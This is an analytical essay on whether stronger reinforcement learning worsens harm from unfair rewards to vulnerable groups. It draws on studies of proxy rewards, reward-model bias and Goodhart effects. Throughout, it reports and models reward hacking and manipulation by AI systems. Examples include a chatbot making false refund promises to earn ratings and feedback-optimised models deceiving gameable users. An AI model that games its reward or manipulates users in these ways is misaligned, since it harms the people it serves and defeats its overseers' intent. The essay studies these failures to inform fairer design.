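# Does more capable reinforcement learning amplify harms from unfair rewards to vulnerable groups?

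## The claim and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system takes an action, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour so that later actions score higher. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robots, recommendation feeds and chatbots. Whoever runs the system chooses how results are scored, and that choice may suit some of the people affected much better than others. Some of those people are also easier to harm, and the question is whether they lose out further as the learning gets better.

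A company might run a customer-support chatbot that customers can rate thumbs-up or thumbs-down after each conversation. Every few weeks, the company retrains the chatbot to collect more thumbs-ups. The company is the administrator, the person or organisation that chooses the reward and deploys the system. The thumbs-up is the reward. The chatbot's policy is the rule, learned in training, that turns what it observes (the customer's messages, perhaps the account records) into a reply. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) describes the same loop in a video app. The designers pick a signal such as total watch-time instead of telling the app which video to show, and the algorithm revises the policy according to how long people watched.

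In the usual formulation, training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Nothing outside this sum has any influence on the policy. Suppose the chatbot tells a customer that a refund is on its way, the customer presses thumbs-up, and the refund never arrives. Unless the customer comes back and leaves a thumbs-down, the false promise has earned full marks.

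The thumbs-up is therefore a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for the true reward, which is harder to measure. A definition of the true reward must specify whose interests it covers. The customer may want a solved problem, while the company may want lower staffing costs or customers who stay. These interests are easy to confuse. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot at Meta partly on heart reactions, which they treated as a practical proxy for satisfaction. They chose hearts in part because hearts correlated with retention. Users whose rate of heart reactions was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. Returning users are valuable to Meta even if the visits don't benefit them.

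A deployed support agent shows the same difficulty with a different measure. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) judged the agent by the share of conversations that closed without a human operator. Closure does not necessarily mean resolution, so the study also tracked repeat contact. In a randomised test against the company's older scripted bot, closures rose from 63.3% to 80.8% and repeat contact within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%. These results are mostly reassuring, though repeat contact also falls when customers give up.

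Capability means how well a learner can find and carry out high-reward policies. It can increase with a larger model, longer training, better observation or finer control over actions. For the support chatbot, better observation might mean access to a customer's past conversations, and finer control a different tone for each customer. Both matter for fairness because a chatbot that cannot tell a trusting customer from a sceptical one has to treat them alike.

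A vulnerable user is a person who is easier to harm or less able to avoid harm, for example because of age, illness, poverty or dependence. The people whom a reward treats badly may not be vulnerable. A reward that shortchanges wealthy customers with complicated accounts, for instance, would be unfair to them without endangering vulnerable users. The worrying case is when the two groups overlap. Donohue, in *CS 184*, a teaching module for a Harvard course on reinforcement learning, asks students to consider both those whom a system makes worst off and those who are least well off in society generally.

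### The claim as a conditional

The claim is that if a fixed reward is unfair to some group of users, a more capable learner will do that group more harm than a less capable one. Let $\pi_c$ be the policy that a learner of capability $c$ reaches under the fixed reward, and let $W_d(\pi_c)$ be how well the disadvantaged group $d$ fares under that policy. The claim is then that $W_d(\pi_c)$ falls as $c$ rises.

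The claim is not true by definition. A more capable chatbot is better both at solving a customer's problem and at sounding as if it had, and either can earn a thumbs-up. Which of these gains outweighs the other may differ between groups of customers, so an unfair reward could still leave everyone better served as the chatbot improves.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) report a general version of the claim, AI safety researchers' argument that improvements in optimisation, without matching progress in avoiding or correcting errors of specification, "will amplify the harms of AI systems". Their own broader-impact statement says that the consequences of misspecified rewards increase as systems become more capable. They also prove theorems about when an incomplete proxy eventually leaves the principal, the person on whose behalf the system acts, worse off.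 Their model has only one principal, and they leave combining several people's preferences to future work, so the model cannot show one group losing more than another.

Fairness researchers start with the groups that could be harmed. Weng (2019), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that designers of systems affecting many people generally don't consider fairness, which could lead to completely unfair outcomes for some of those people. A later survey with the same main title, *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), makes a similar point about algorithms that pursue performance rewards without fairness constraints. Its example is a video platform that promotes white creators over minority creators until the minority creators leave. Both warnings would apply however capable the learner is.

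Two policy papers come closer to connecting these lines of thought. Gilbert and colleagues list harms linked to social media platforms, including disturbing videos aimed at children and an apparent mental health crisis among teenage users. They write that reinforcement learning is "poised to exacerbate current problems" because it is well suited to sequential data. This was a forecast, since they acknowledge that the platforms relied largely on other kinds of machine learning. Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby (2021), in *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that growing data collection may do the most harm to groups who are already vulnerable or discriminated against, and that reinforcement learning is likely to make this worse to the extent that it encourages surveillance and makes online targeting more precise.

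Much of that second argument depends on the technology spreading, which is a different mechanism from the one in the conditional. A company can harm more people by installing the same chatbot in more places, without making it more capable. Whittlestone and colleagues also deny that technical progress always makes matters worse. A learner that needs less data, for instance, could be easier to deploy in risky settings but also weaken the incentive for mass surveillance.

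### Careless and deliberate unfairness

Bad rewards arise in two situations that call for different remedies, though discussions often treat them as one. In the careless case, the system departs from what the administrator wanted. The support company wants solved problems, believes that thumbs-ups measure them, and ends up with a chatbot that soothes people instead. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the proxy reward in ways that fail the true reward, here the company's own as well as the customer's. In the standard toy example, which Whittlestone and colleagues retell, a program trained on a boat-racing game circled endlessly to knock over targets for points and never finished the race. Meta's chatbot did something similar but milder. When Han and colleagues put the most weight on hearts, heart reactions rose by 28%, but the chatbot also began ending conversations unnecessarily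 with affectionate goodbyes, which had tended to attract hearts but which nobody at Meta had asked for. Such mistakes are still hard to prevent, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes writing rewards that faithfully reflect the designer's intent as a fundamental challenge.

In the deliberate case, the system does what the administrator wanted, at the users' expense. For example, the support company might want to pay out less money, so it rewards the chatbot for every conversation that ends without a refund. The chatbot learns that some customers give up after one discouraging reply, so it discourages them.

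This does not require malice. Whittlestone and colleagues describe rewards that capture exactly what a designer intended and still harm other people, perhaps unintentionally, as when a social media company optimises for clicks. They add that even well-meant rewards tend to favour those who design or profit from them. An administrator who never thought about vulnerable users could therefore count as either careless or deliberate. A workable test is whether the administrator changes the reward after learning of the harm. If so, the harm was careless, but keeping the reward while understanding the harm makes it deliberate, whatever the original motive.

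The remark about amplified harms concerns mistakes in specifying the reward, so as it stands it applies only to rewards that are unfair through carelessness. A deliberately unfair reward contains no mistake from the administrator's point of view, so it needs a separate, simpler argument. If the administrator's gain comes from users' losses, a learner that produces more of that gain also produces more of those losses. The argument is weaker when the gain has other sources, such as lower running costs.

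Careless and deliberate harms also need different remedies. Better methods for making a system follow its administrator's intentions should reduce the careless harms but may increase the deliberate ones. The stated aim of *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) is to produce agents that act on the correct intended goal, but according to its impact statement, a malicious user could apply the same approach to align agents in a harmful way.

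### Absolute harm and the gap

"More harm to the disadvantaged group" can mean absolute harm, where the group ends up worse off than before anyone used the system, or a widening gap, where the group falls further behind everyone else. The invented figures below are the percentages of customers whose problems get solved without a chatbot, with a weak chatbot, and under four possible results of replacing it with a strong one.

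| Situation | Other customers | Vulnerable customers | Gap | Result for vulnerable customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 70 | 60 | 10 | starting point |
| Weak chatbot | 75 | 63 | 12 | slightly better off |
| Strong chatbot | 90 | 68 | 22 | better off, further behind |
| Strong chatbot | 90 | 61 | 29 | worse than with the weak chatbot, no absolute harm |
| Strong chatbot | 90 | 50 | 40 | absolute harm, further behind |
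| Strong chatbot | 55 | 50 | 5 | absolute harm, smaller gap |

In the last row, the gap narrows although both groups lose. A regulator who tracked only the gap would record an improvement, so the two measures need to be kept separate. Levelling down means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other.

Which measure matters more depends partly on the setting. If a better chatbot solves more problems for everyone but improves less for elderly customers, many people would accept it. If customers compete for something scarce, such as same-day repair appointments, a group that falls behind loses appointments to the others. The starting point can also change. Once the company has closed its telephone line, a customer who cannot use the chatbot is worse off than before, even if the chatbot's record looks good.

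### What would count as evidence

A clean test would train several versions of the chatbot on the same thumbs-up reward, changing only capability, and check some weeks later whether each customer's problem had gone away. It would report results for vulnerable customers separately and include a comparison group served the old way. The absolute version would be supported if the success rate among vulnerable customers fell below that of the old service and kept falling as capability rose. The gap version would only require the difference between the groups to grow. If vulnerable customers did steadily better with each stronger chatbot, the absolute version would be wrong for that reward, though the gap could still be growing. Equal losses in both groups would be consistent with the general worry about amplified harm but would count against the specific worry that vulnerable people are harmed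 more.

Separate reporting is essential because an average can hide losses in a small group. Suppose the success rate falls by 20 points for 5% of a company's customers and rises by 5 points for the other 95%. The overall rate rises by 3.75 points, so the company could report an improvement.

Existing studies usually include some of these elements. Han and colleagues compared three versions of one chatbot that weighted heart reactions differently. This varied the reward and kept the learner the same, but the claim requires the reverse. Stoianov and colleagues compared a trained agent with a scripted bot, which differed in many ways besides capability. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did separate their simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Some of these users were gameable, meaning that they gave positive feedback to responses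 that harmed them. The paper includes a prediction that more powerful optimisers would make manipulation more effective, but its main experiments did not vary the optimiser's strength.

To distinguish careless from deliberate unfairness, we also need to measure how well the administrator meets its own goals. If the support company gets more thumbs-ups but also more complaints and cancellations, the reward is hurting the company as well as its customers, so the company has its own reason to fix it. It lacks that reason if profits rise as vulnerable customers lose. Evidence that the company knew about the harm would settle whether the unfairness was deliberate, such as internal complaint figures that managers read before deciding to keep the reward. Profits alone would not, because a company can gain from a harm it has not noticed.

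## How a reward comes to treat one group worse

Unfairness usually enters a reward through an ordinary decision about what to measure or how to add up the results, rather than a deliberate choice to serve a group such as elderly customers badly. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts faulty proxy rewards into three types and illustrates them with road traffic. A city gets the weights wrong if it wants short commutes and low carbon emissions but penalises hard acceleration too lightly. It gets the concept wrong if it treats a high average speed as equivalent to short commutes, because a system can raise the average by holding a few cars on a slip road so that the many cars on the highway never have to brake for them. It gets the scope wrong if it measures speed only on highways, because the system can then push congestion onto local streets.

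These types describe how a proxy differs from the true reward, which here covers the interests of everyone in the city. The types aren't defined by who is worse off, but some people in the examples are, such as the drivers stuck on the slip road and the people who live on the local streets.

### Revenue that comes from harm

An online casino might train a system to decide which customers receive free bets, and when, using the amount each customer loses over the following month as the reward. A free bet might lead a casual player to lose money for one more evening. The same offer might lead a problem gambler who has just had a heavy loss to lose far more, because that person finds it hard to stop. The system can learn this without any concept of addiction, by trying offers at different times and repeating the ones followed by larger losses. Problem gamblers then lose more money, and the system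 is rewarded for it.

If the casino wants only revenue, it has made none of the three errors, because the proxy matches a true reward that covers only the casino's interests. A video platform that rewards watch-time is different, because an hour of watching may be good or bad for the viewer. Pan and colleagues cite earlier work on YouTube, where optimising for watch-time harmed user satisfaction, a result that a platform may regret out of self-interest.

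The casino could spot the problem before switching the system on by checking its records for how much of gamblers' past losses came from people who had tried to close their accounts or asked for limits on their bets. If that share is large, a revenue-maximising system is likely to concentrate on those people. A small share would be less conclusive, since the system might find ways of drawing money from vulnerable gamblers that the casino had never tried.

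### People outside the count

A support company might reward its chatbot only for problems that account holders report as solved. If a woman who manages her father's account after his stroke asks for help, the chatbot cannot match her to the account, so it earns no reward for helping her. If turning carers away shortens the queue for account holders, the chatbot earns more reward by turning them away, and the father goes without help.

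In symbols, the company maximises

$$R(\pi)=\sum_{i\in M}u_i(\pi),$$

where $M$ is the set of people it measures and $u_i(\pi)$ is how well person $i$ fares under policy $\pi$. A change that gives the people in $M$ a tiny benefit raises $R$, no matter how much it costs anyone outside $M$.

Leaving out the carers is an error of scope, but a reward can also harm people it does cover by leaving out something that matters to them. In one of Pan and colleagues' simulations, the reward for an insulin-dosing system reflected the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but not the cost of treatment. That reward may suit a well-insured patient, but a poorer patient might choose the treatment with the lowest expected cost. Pan and colleagues class this as a wrong concept because the reward measures risk instead of cost.

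An administrator can find such gaps without data by listing the people the system affects and asking whether the reward would fall if the system harmed them. Waiting for evidence is riskier, because a company that has never measured how carers fare would not see harm to them in its figures.

### Small and expensive groups in a sum

Counting everyone does not solve the problem if the reward is a simple total. Weng argues that a system maximising a single total may reach the best overall result by unjustly sacrificing some users. Suppose a change to the chatbot gives each majority customer a gain $g$ and each minority customer a loss $l$. If the minority makes up a fraction $q$ of all customers, the total rises whenever

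$$(1-q)\,g > q\,l.$$

With $q$ at 5%, the change pays as long as each minority customer loses less than 19 times what each majority customer gains.

A group can also lose out because its members take longer to serve. Suppose the chatbot passes hard cases to human staff, who can solve six an hour, or only two an hour when the customers need an interpreter. If the reward is the number of problems solved, the chatbot will learn to send staff the cases that don't need an interpreter for as long as any are waiting. This would happen even if half of all customers needed an interpreter.

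Weng tested the argument on a simulated road junction with eight lanes, where a learner controlled the traffic lights. When the learner minimised the average wait over all lanes, the average fell to 420.72 time steps, but the waits were unequal across lanes. A second controller, which put more weight on the worst-off lanes, spread the waiting much more evenly and averaged 427.05. The first controller's average was therefore about 1.5% lower, at the expense of drivers in the slow lanes. These results are preliminary and come from a single junction. An engineer could have caught the problem in the simulator by printing the wait for each lane, but the overall average alone would have made the first controller look better.

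In Pan and colleagues' terms, this looks like a case of wrong weights. The proxy includes everybody's outcome but gives too little weight to the people who are doing worst. Weng points out, however, that adjusting the weights may not be enough. Suppose the support company can choose among three policies. The first solves 10 problems for one group and none for the other, the second does the reverse, and the third solves 4 for each. The fault here lies in adding the outcomes, because no choice of weights gives the third policy the highest score. If the weights are $w$ and $1-w$, the third policy scores 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5. Alternating between the first two would average 5 problems for each group, but that only helps customers who come back often enough to get both.

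Many chatbots inherit a version of this problem from their reward models. A reward model is a program that developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers, and that then scores new answers in those people's place. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, argue that fitting one reward model to everybody lets majority preferences dominate. The standard formula shows why. It sets the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 at

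$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}},$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two scores. If 80% of raters like brief answers and 20% like detailed ones, the best fit gives the brief answer a lead of $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. A chatbot that maximises the score then gives brief answers to everyone, including the 20%.

In a controlled test without noise, Gopinadh and colleagues kept the groups' preferences separate during reward learning instead of averaging them. The difference in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points, and overall accuracy rose from 46.9% to 67.9%. Developers can check whether a learned reward is less accurate for some groups before they use it to train a chatbot, but only if they have recorded which group each rating came from.

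### A measure that fits one group worse

A proxy can cover everyone, with sensible weights, and still reflect one group's interests less accurately than others'. The best-known example comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm of a kind that health systems use to select patients with complex needs for extra help. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and health systems treated a high predicted cost as a sign of great need.

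A patient's medical costs depend on access to care as well as on illness. Suppose, with invented figures, that a health system spends $1,000 on each unit of illness in a white patient but only $800 in a Black patient, and offers extra help to anyone whose costs reach $10,000. A Black patient would then need 12.5 units of illness to qualify, compared with 10 for a white patient.

Obermeyer and colleagues tested for this by comparing patients with the same risk score. They found that the Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Without this disparity, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those given extra help, instead of 17.7%.

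The algorithm predicted costs from records. Unlike a reinforcement learner, it did not try out actions to see which ones scored well, so the study shows how a measure can be unfair but not what a reinforcement learner would do with it. A reinforcement learner could make matters worse in a way that a predictor cannot. If it were rewarded for lowering patients' costs, as a stand-in for improving their health, it could earn that reward by making appointments harder to get.

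In Pan and colleagues' terms, the health systems had the wrong concept because they used spending to represent sickness. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* notes that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, so the usual audit of accuracy would have found nothing wrong. Finding the bias required a second measure of need, such as the number of active chronic conditions, broken down by race. That study compared three possible targets using 1,024 patient records, about 3% of the data available, and concluded that this sample was large enough to identify the least biased one.

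Asking what problem the algorithm was meant to solve could therefore have revealed the fault before deployment. Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) makes this question the first step of an audit. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) suggests why nobody caught the fault. The data scientists may not have realised how far unequal access would distort costs, and the compliance staff may not have known how to audit for it. The same article cautions that the original finding concerned one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The manufacturer partly addressed that concern by confirming the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined costs with health, which reduced the bias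 by more than 80% on one measure.

### Reward models that treat groups differently

Reward models bring the same weakness into reinforcement learning, because a chatbot learns to maximise their scores. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a dialect that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. They took 1,843 prompts, each with one preferred and one rejected answer, and translated all the prompts and answers into the dialect using rules that its speakers had checked. They then counted how often each model still gave the preferred answer the higher score.

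All 17 models did worse on the translated text. The average drop was 4 percentage points, ranging from 1 to 7, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. One model scored a refusal higher when the question was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but scored the answer that gave out a PIN higher when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?". Mire and colleagues suggest that the models did worse partly because the data used to train reward models contain little African American Language. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues point to a similar cause in *Fairness-Aware Reward Optimization*: the raters are a skewed sample, and groups disagree about which answers are good.

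The models also gave lower scores to answers translated into African American Language than to the same answers in mainstream English. That result did not hold up well on human-written text. Across 2,365 pairs, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher and two showed no significant difference. Neither test is ideal, because the first used translated text and the second used mostly tweets with no prompt, which reward models don't normally score.

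In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) also found mixed results across ten reward models. Each model scored the same correct answer twice, once after a reasoning problem in standard English and once after the same problem in African American Language. Eight models scored the two versions significantly differently, but which version scored higher depended on the task. On average, the models gave higher scores after standard English for algorithm problems and after the dialect for logic and planning problems. All the effects were small.

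Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, explain that GRPO, a widely used training method, compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. A bias that takes half a point off every answer to a dialect prompt therefore does not affect training, but one that changes the ranking of those answers does. This makes the drop in accuracy that Mire and colleagues found more worrying, because the models put the wrong answer first. The drop may overstate the effect on ordinary use, though, since they translated the answers into dialect too, and a chatbot may well reply to a dialect question in mainstream English.

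Demir and colleagues separated the two kinds of bias in one reward model. They took prompts where race or gender should make no difference, swapped "black" for "white" or "female" for "male", and scored identical answers under both versions. The white version received the higher score in 69.0% of comparisons and the male version in 73.8%. Most of the difference was a constant shift of about 0.24 points, which does not affect training with GRPO. But switching from the black prompt to the white one raised the scores of answers a chatbot had written for the white version by 0.331 points, and those of answers written for the black version by only 0.153. The reward model therefore also favoured answers tailored to the stated group, and that preference does affect training. After 1,000 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, a small language model gave better answers overall, but its answers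 also differed more by race and gender in ways the task did not justify. This is evidence of unequal treatment, but it does not show that any group was harmed in absolute terms.

A reward model can favour a disadvantaged group. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, attached short statements of identity to identical answers and had a reward model trained on legal-advice posts choose between them. The model preferred "I am a woman" to "I am a man" in about 90% of comparisons, and "I am black" to "I am white" in about 79%. Accuracy fell by 9 percentage points when the better answer carried the male statement and the worse answer carried the female one. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared the opinions implied by seven reward models with survey answers from 60 demographic groups. The models tended to match the same groups best,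 including people earning under $30,000 a year. Matching people's opinions is not the same as serving them well, but the result is evidence against assuming that reward models always serve poor people worst.

A bias can also depend on a person's circumstances. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) reports that reward models score identical answers differently depending on the psychological state the user describes. Psychological state is more closely tied to vulnerability than race or gender is, since the same person may be easier to harm on a bad day. Here too, a uniform shift in scores would cancel out during training under GRPO.

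Developers can run most of these swap tests on a reward model before training a chatbot with it. The tests only reveal differences between groups that someone thought to compare, and the answer format also matters. One remedy that Demir and colleagues tried did well on benchmarks with multiple-choice or yes/no answers but much worse when the chatbot wrote freely, which is how most people use chatbots.

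### Feedback against one's own interests

A thumbs-up reflects some people's interests better than others'. Suppose a lender's chatbot learns from customer ratings, and a man already behind on his payments tells it that another loan will solve his problems. He rates it well if it agrees and badly if it suggests debt advice. The chatbot learns from ratings like his to agree, and the harm to him comes months later. A customer with savings who gets the same answer may lose very little.

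Demir and colleagues cite earlier findings that reward models can favour answers matching the user's stated views, even when the ratings come from paid annotators. The people most at risk are those with mistaken views on matters where a mistake has serious consequences. In experiments, researchers represent these people with gameable users, who reward answers that harm them.

This fault is harder to notice than the use of cost for medical need, which could be checked against a second measure in the patients' records. Asking the customers again would produce the same misleading answer, so the lender needs other evidence, such as missed payments or the judgement of a debt adviser who reads the conversations. Missed payments arrive only after deployment. An adviser could review a pilot version, but might not see the relevant conversations. If 2% of customers are at risk, a random sample of 50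 conversations has a 36% chance of including none of them. Ratings that track satisfaction well on average don't rule out the fault, since Pan and colleagues saw reward hacking even where the proxy and true rewards were strongly correlated.

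## Why a stronger optimiser can make an unfair reward more harmful

A more capable learner has more policies to choose from. If it can also carry out every policy that a weaker learner could, its best attainable reward is at least as high. Write $\Pi_1$ for the policies within the weaker learner's reach and $\Pi_2$ for a larger set that contains them all. Then

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi_2}R(\pi)\;\ge\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi_1}R(\pi).$$

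Nothing else follows from capability alone. The inequality is about the reward $R$, and a group's welfare may rise or fall as $R$ rises.

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, analyses chatbots that developers train on human preferences. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and a smaller $\lambda$ means harder optimisation. If the score matches true quality, training never lowers expected quality, however hard the developer optimises. If the score also credits an irrelevant feature, such as a flattering tone, hard optimisation can favour answers that have the feature but are otherwise poor. Quality can then fall even though the score seemed to predict it well during training.

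One reward can also help some people and hurt others. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) summarise all of a model's choices in a single vector, its impact $\psi$. They assume that person $n$, whose preferences form the vector $\theta_n$, has welfare $\theta_n^\top\psi$, measured relative to a model that chooses at random. They prove that making a model follow some target preferences more decisively never lowers welfare measured by those preferences. A person with exactly opposite preferences therefore never gains and usually keeps losing. This is the clearest case of greater capability increasing harm, but few vulnerable users have such opposed preferences. An elderly customer wants much the same from a support chatbot as anyone else does, and is more likely to lose out because helping her takes more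 resources.

### Two groups and one budget

Imagine a company that serves two groups of customers from one budget. Group A receives benefit $a$, group B receives benefit $b$, and the company can afford any combination that satisfies

$$a^2+4b^2\le 100.$$

Because of the squares, each extra unit of benefit takes more resources than the last. The factor of 4 means that group B takes more resources to serve, perhaps because its members need an interpreter. If both groups start at a benefit of 3, the company is using 45 of its 100 units of resources.

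A learner that maximises $a+b$ splits the budget so that the last unit spent adds the same benefit in either group. Small increases in benefit use budget at a rate of $2a$ per unit in group A and $8b$ per unit in group B, and these rates are equal when $a=4b$. Substituting this into the budget gives $20b^2=100$, so $b$ is about 2.24 and $a$ about 8.94. The same method gives the other results below.

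| Start (A, B) | Reward | Optimisation | A | B | Change for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | $a+b$ | halfway | 5.97 | 2.62 | −0.38 |
| (3, 3) | $a+b$ | full | 8.94 | 2.24 | −0.76 |
| (3, 3) | $a+0.5b$ | full | 9.70 | 1.21 | −1.79 |
| (3, 3) | $a$ | full | 10.00 | 0.00 | −3.00 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | $a+b$ | full | 8.94 | 2.24 | +0.74 |

The reward $a+b$ counts both groups equally, but B still ends up worse off than before because the learner moves spending to wherever it raises that total most. Halving B's weight more than doubles B's loss, and removing B from the reward leaves B with nothing. The halfway learner, which moves in a straight line towards the optimum and stops halfway, does half as much harm to B as the full learner. From this starting point, greater capability makes B worse off in absolute terms and widens the gap between the groups.

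The last row has the same reward and budget, but B gains, even though the gap still grows from zero to 6.71. Whether B ends up worse off in absolute terms therefore depends on how well the company treated it before. Customers who relied on patient, expensive telephone support have much more to lose from a stronger optimiser than customers whom the old service neglected. A reward that favoured whichever group was behind would lead the optimiser to a different point.

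### When the reward leaves a group out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems cover rewards that omit something entirely, as the reward $a$ omits B. Their model describes the world by $L$ attributes. More of any attribute is better for the principal but uses up more of a shared resource, and each attribute has a minimum value. The learner's reward depends on only some of the attributes, and the learner changes the world step by step until that reward is as high as possible.

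By Theorem 1, if this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor in that state. If one were still above its floor, the learner could earn more by lowering it slightly and using the freed resource on an attribute that the reward counts, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designer values the sum of all four, but the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designer rewards only revenue and engagement quality. Overall utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same eventually happens whichever two attributes the designer picks.

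If the reward is the sum of revenue and engagement, and the other two attributes can't go below zero, full optimisation takes revenue and engagement to 7.07 each and the other two to 0, for a total of 14.1. The best possible total is 20, with all four at 5. A feed that began with revenue and engagement at 2 and the other two at 6 had a total of 16, so full optimisation gives a lower total than leaving the feed unchanged.

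We can extend the paper's model to several groups by letting each attribute stand for one group's welfare and the principal's utility stand for the welfare of society as a whole. Theorem 1 then implies that complete optimisation drives the welfare of any group missing from the reward down to its minimum, as happened to B at (10, 0). This happens even if the reward doesn't penalise B's welfare, because moving whatever B still has to a group included in the reward increases the reward.

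The worst outcome for B depends on the business. In the two-group example, the company neglects B, leaving it at zero because going lower would save nothing. A casino, however, can turn a gambler's losses into revenue. To represent this, we can replace the budget with $a+2b\le 10$ and let $b$ fall as low as −20. A learner that maximises $a$ now chooses (50, −20), so most of A's gain comes from B's loss.

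Theorem 2 is about overall utility and needs more assumptions. For every level of utility $u$, the set of states that are feasible and at least as good as $u$ must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, a large enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are a typical reason for this to hold. If it does, completely optimising any incomplete reward reduces utility to any chosen level, provided that some omitted attribute has a low enough minimum.

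The casino version does not meet this condition if society's welfare is $a+b$. Each unit taken from B gives A two units, so the total rises from 6 to 30 while B is ruined. The group version of the argument therefore needs only Theorem 1. A regulator looking for the collapse in overall utility that Theorem 2 describes would not find it in this case.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a milder conclusion. Their agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several aspects of quality, guided partly by the evaluation and partly by aims of the designer that it absorbed in training. They prove that the agent puts less than the ideal effort into the aspects nobody evaluates, a result they trace to Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 work on employees who neglect tasks that are hard to measure.

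The same extension to groups works here. Suppose A and B matter equally to the designer, but the evaluation covers only A and accounts for half of the agent's motivation. If benefits grow with the square root of effort, B receives 20% of the effort instead of the ideal 50%. That is unfair to B, but much better than the floor, and B could still be better off than before anyone used the system.

### Gains that turn into losses

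A group may benefit from a reward for some time before it starts to lose. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains it geometrically. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies then form a solid shape with flat sides, and every reward corresponds to a direction through that shape. Training moves the policy roughly in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest.

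Inside the shape, moving in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward, provided that the angle between the two reward directions is less than 90 degrees. Eventually the policy reaches a side and has to turn. It then moves along the side in whatever direction still raises the proxy, and the true reward may now fall. Each further side forces another turn, after which the true reward may start to fall if it hasn't already.

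The two-group example behaves the same way, though its boundary is curved. Here the proxy is $a+b$ and the true reward is B's welfare alone. From (3, 3), the fastest way to raise $a+b$ is to raise both equally, until the budget runs out at (4.47, 4.47). An auditor who checked on B during this stage would have approved the reward, because B's welfare rises by almost half. After that, the learner can raise $a+b$ further only by moving spending from B to A, and it continues until it reaches (8.94, 2.24), where B is worse off than at the start.

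Karwowski and colleagues tested how common such reversals are by training policies in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments, which shows that reversals are neither rare nor inevitable. The proxies were random blends of the true reward and another random reward, so this figure does not estimate how often a company's chosen reward would fail.

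Their remedy is to stop early. A developer who knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most $\theta$ should stop as soon as

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved}}<\sin(\theta)\,\lVert R\rVert,$$

where $\lVert R\rVert$ is the length of the proxy's direction vector. In the two-group example, $\theta$ is 45 degrees and the right-hand side equals 1. While both groups are gaining, each unit of distance earns 1.41. Once the learner starts to slide along the boundary, it earns at most 0.73, so the rule stops it at (4.47, 4.47), where B is doing best.

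In the simulations, early stopping prevented every reversal but gave up between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. In the two-group example, the company gives up a fifth of the reward it could have had, and A gets half as much as under full optimisation. Early stopping also requires someone to know how far the reward departs from B's interests. If the reward were $a-b$, so that the company profited directly from B's losses, B would lose from the first step and no stopping point would help.

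A small angle makes a reversal less likely but doesn't rule it out. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, construct a case where a slight error in the reward leads to the worst possible policy. To adapt their case to a support chatbot, suppose that filling in a repair form lowers the customer's welfare by 1 point, and the repair that follows raises it by 20. After each repair, about 100 steps pass before the customer needs another. The reward is correct except that it gives 1 point for filling in the form, because the people who rated the chatbot knew that forms lead to repairs.

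A chatbot earns about 0.2 points of reward per step by arranging repairs, since most steps involve waiting, but 1 point per step by keeping the customer filling in forms forever. The fully optimised policy is therefore endless paperwork, and the customer loses 1 point at every step. A chatbot too weak to discover this policy would do less harm.

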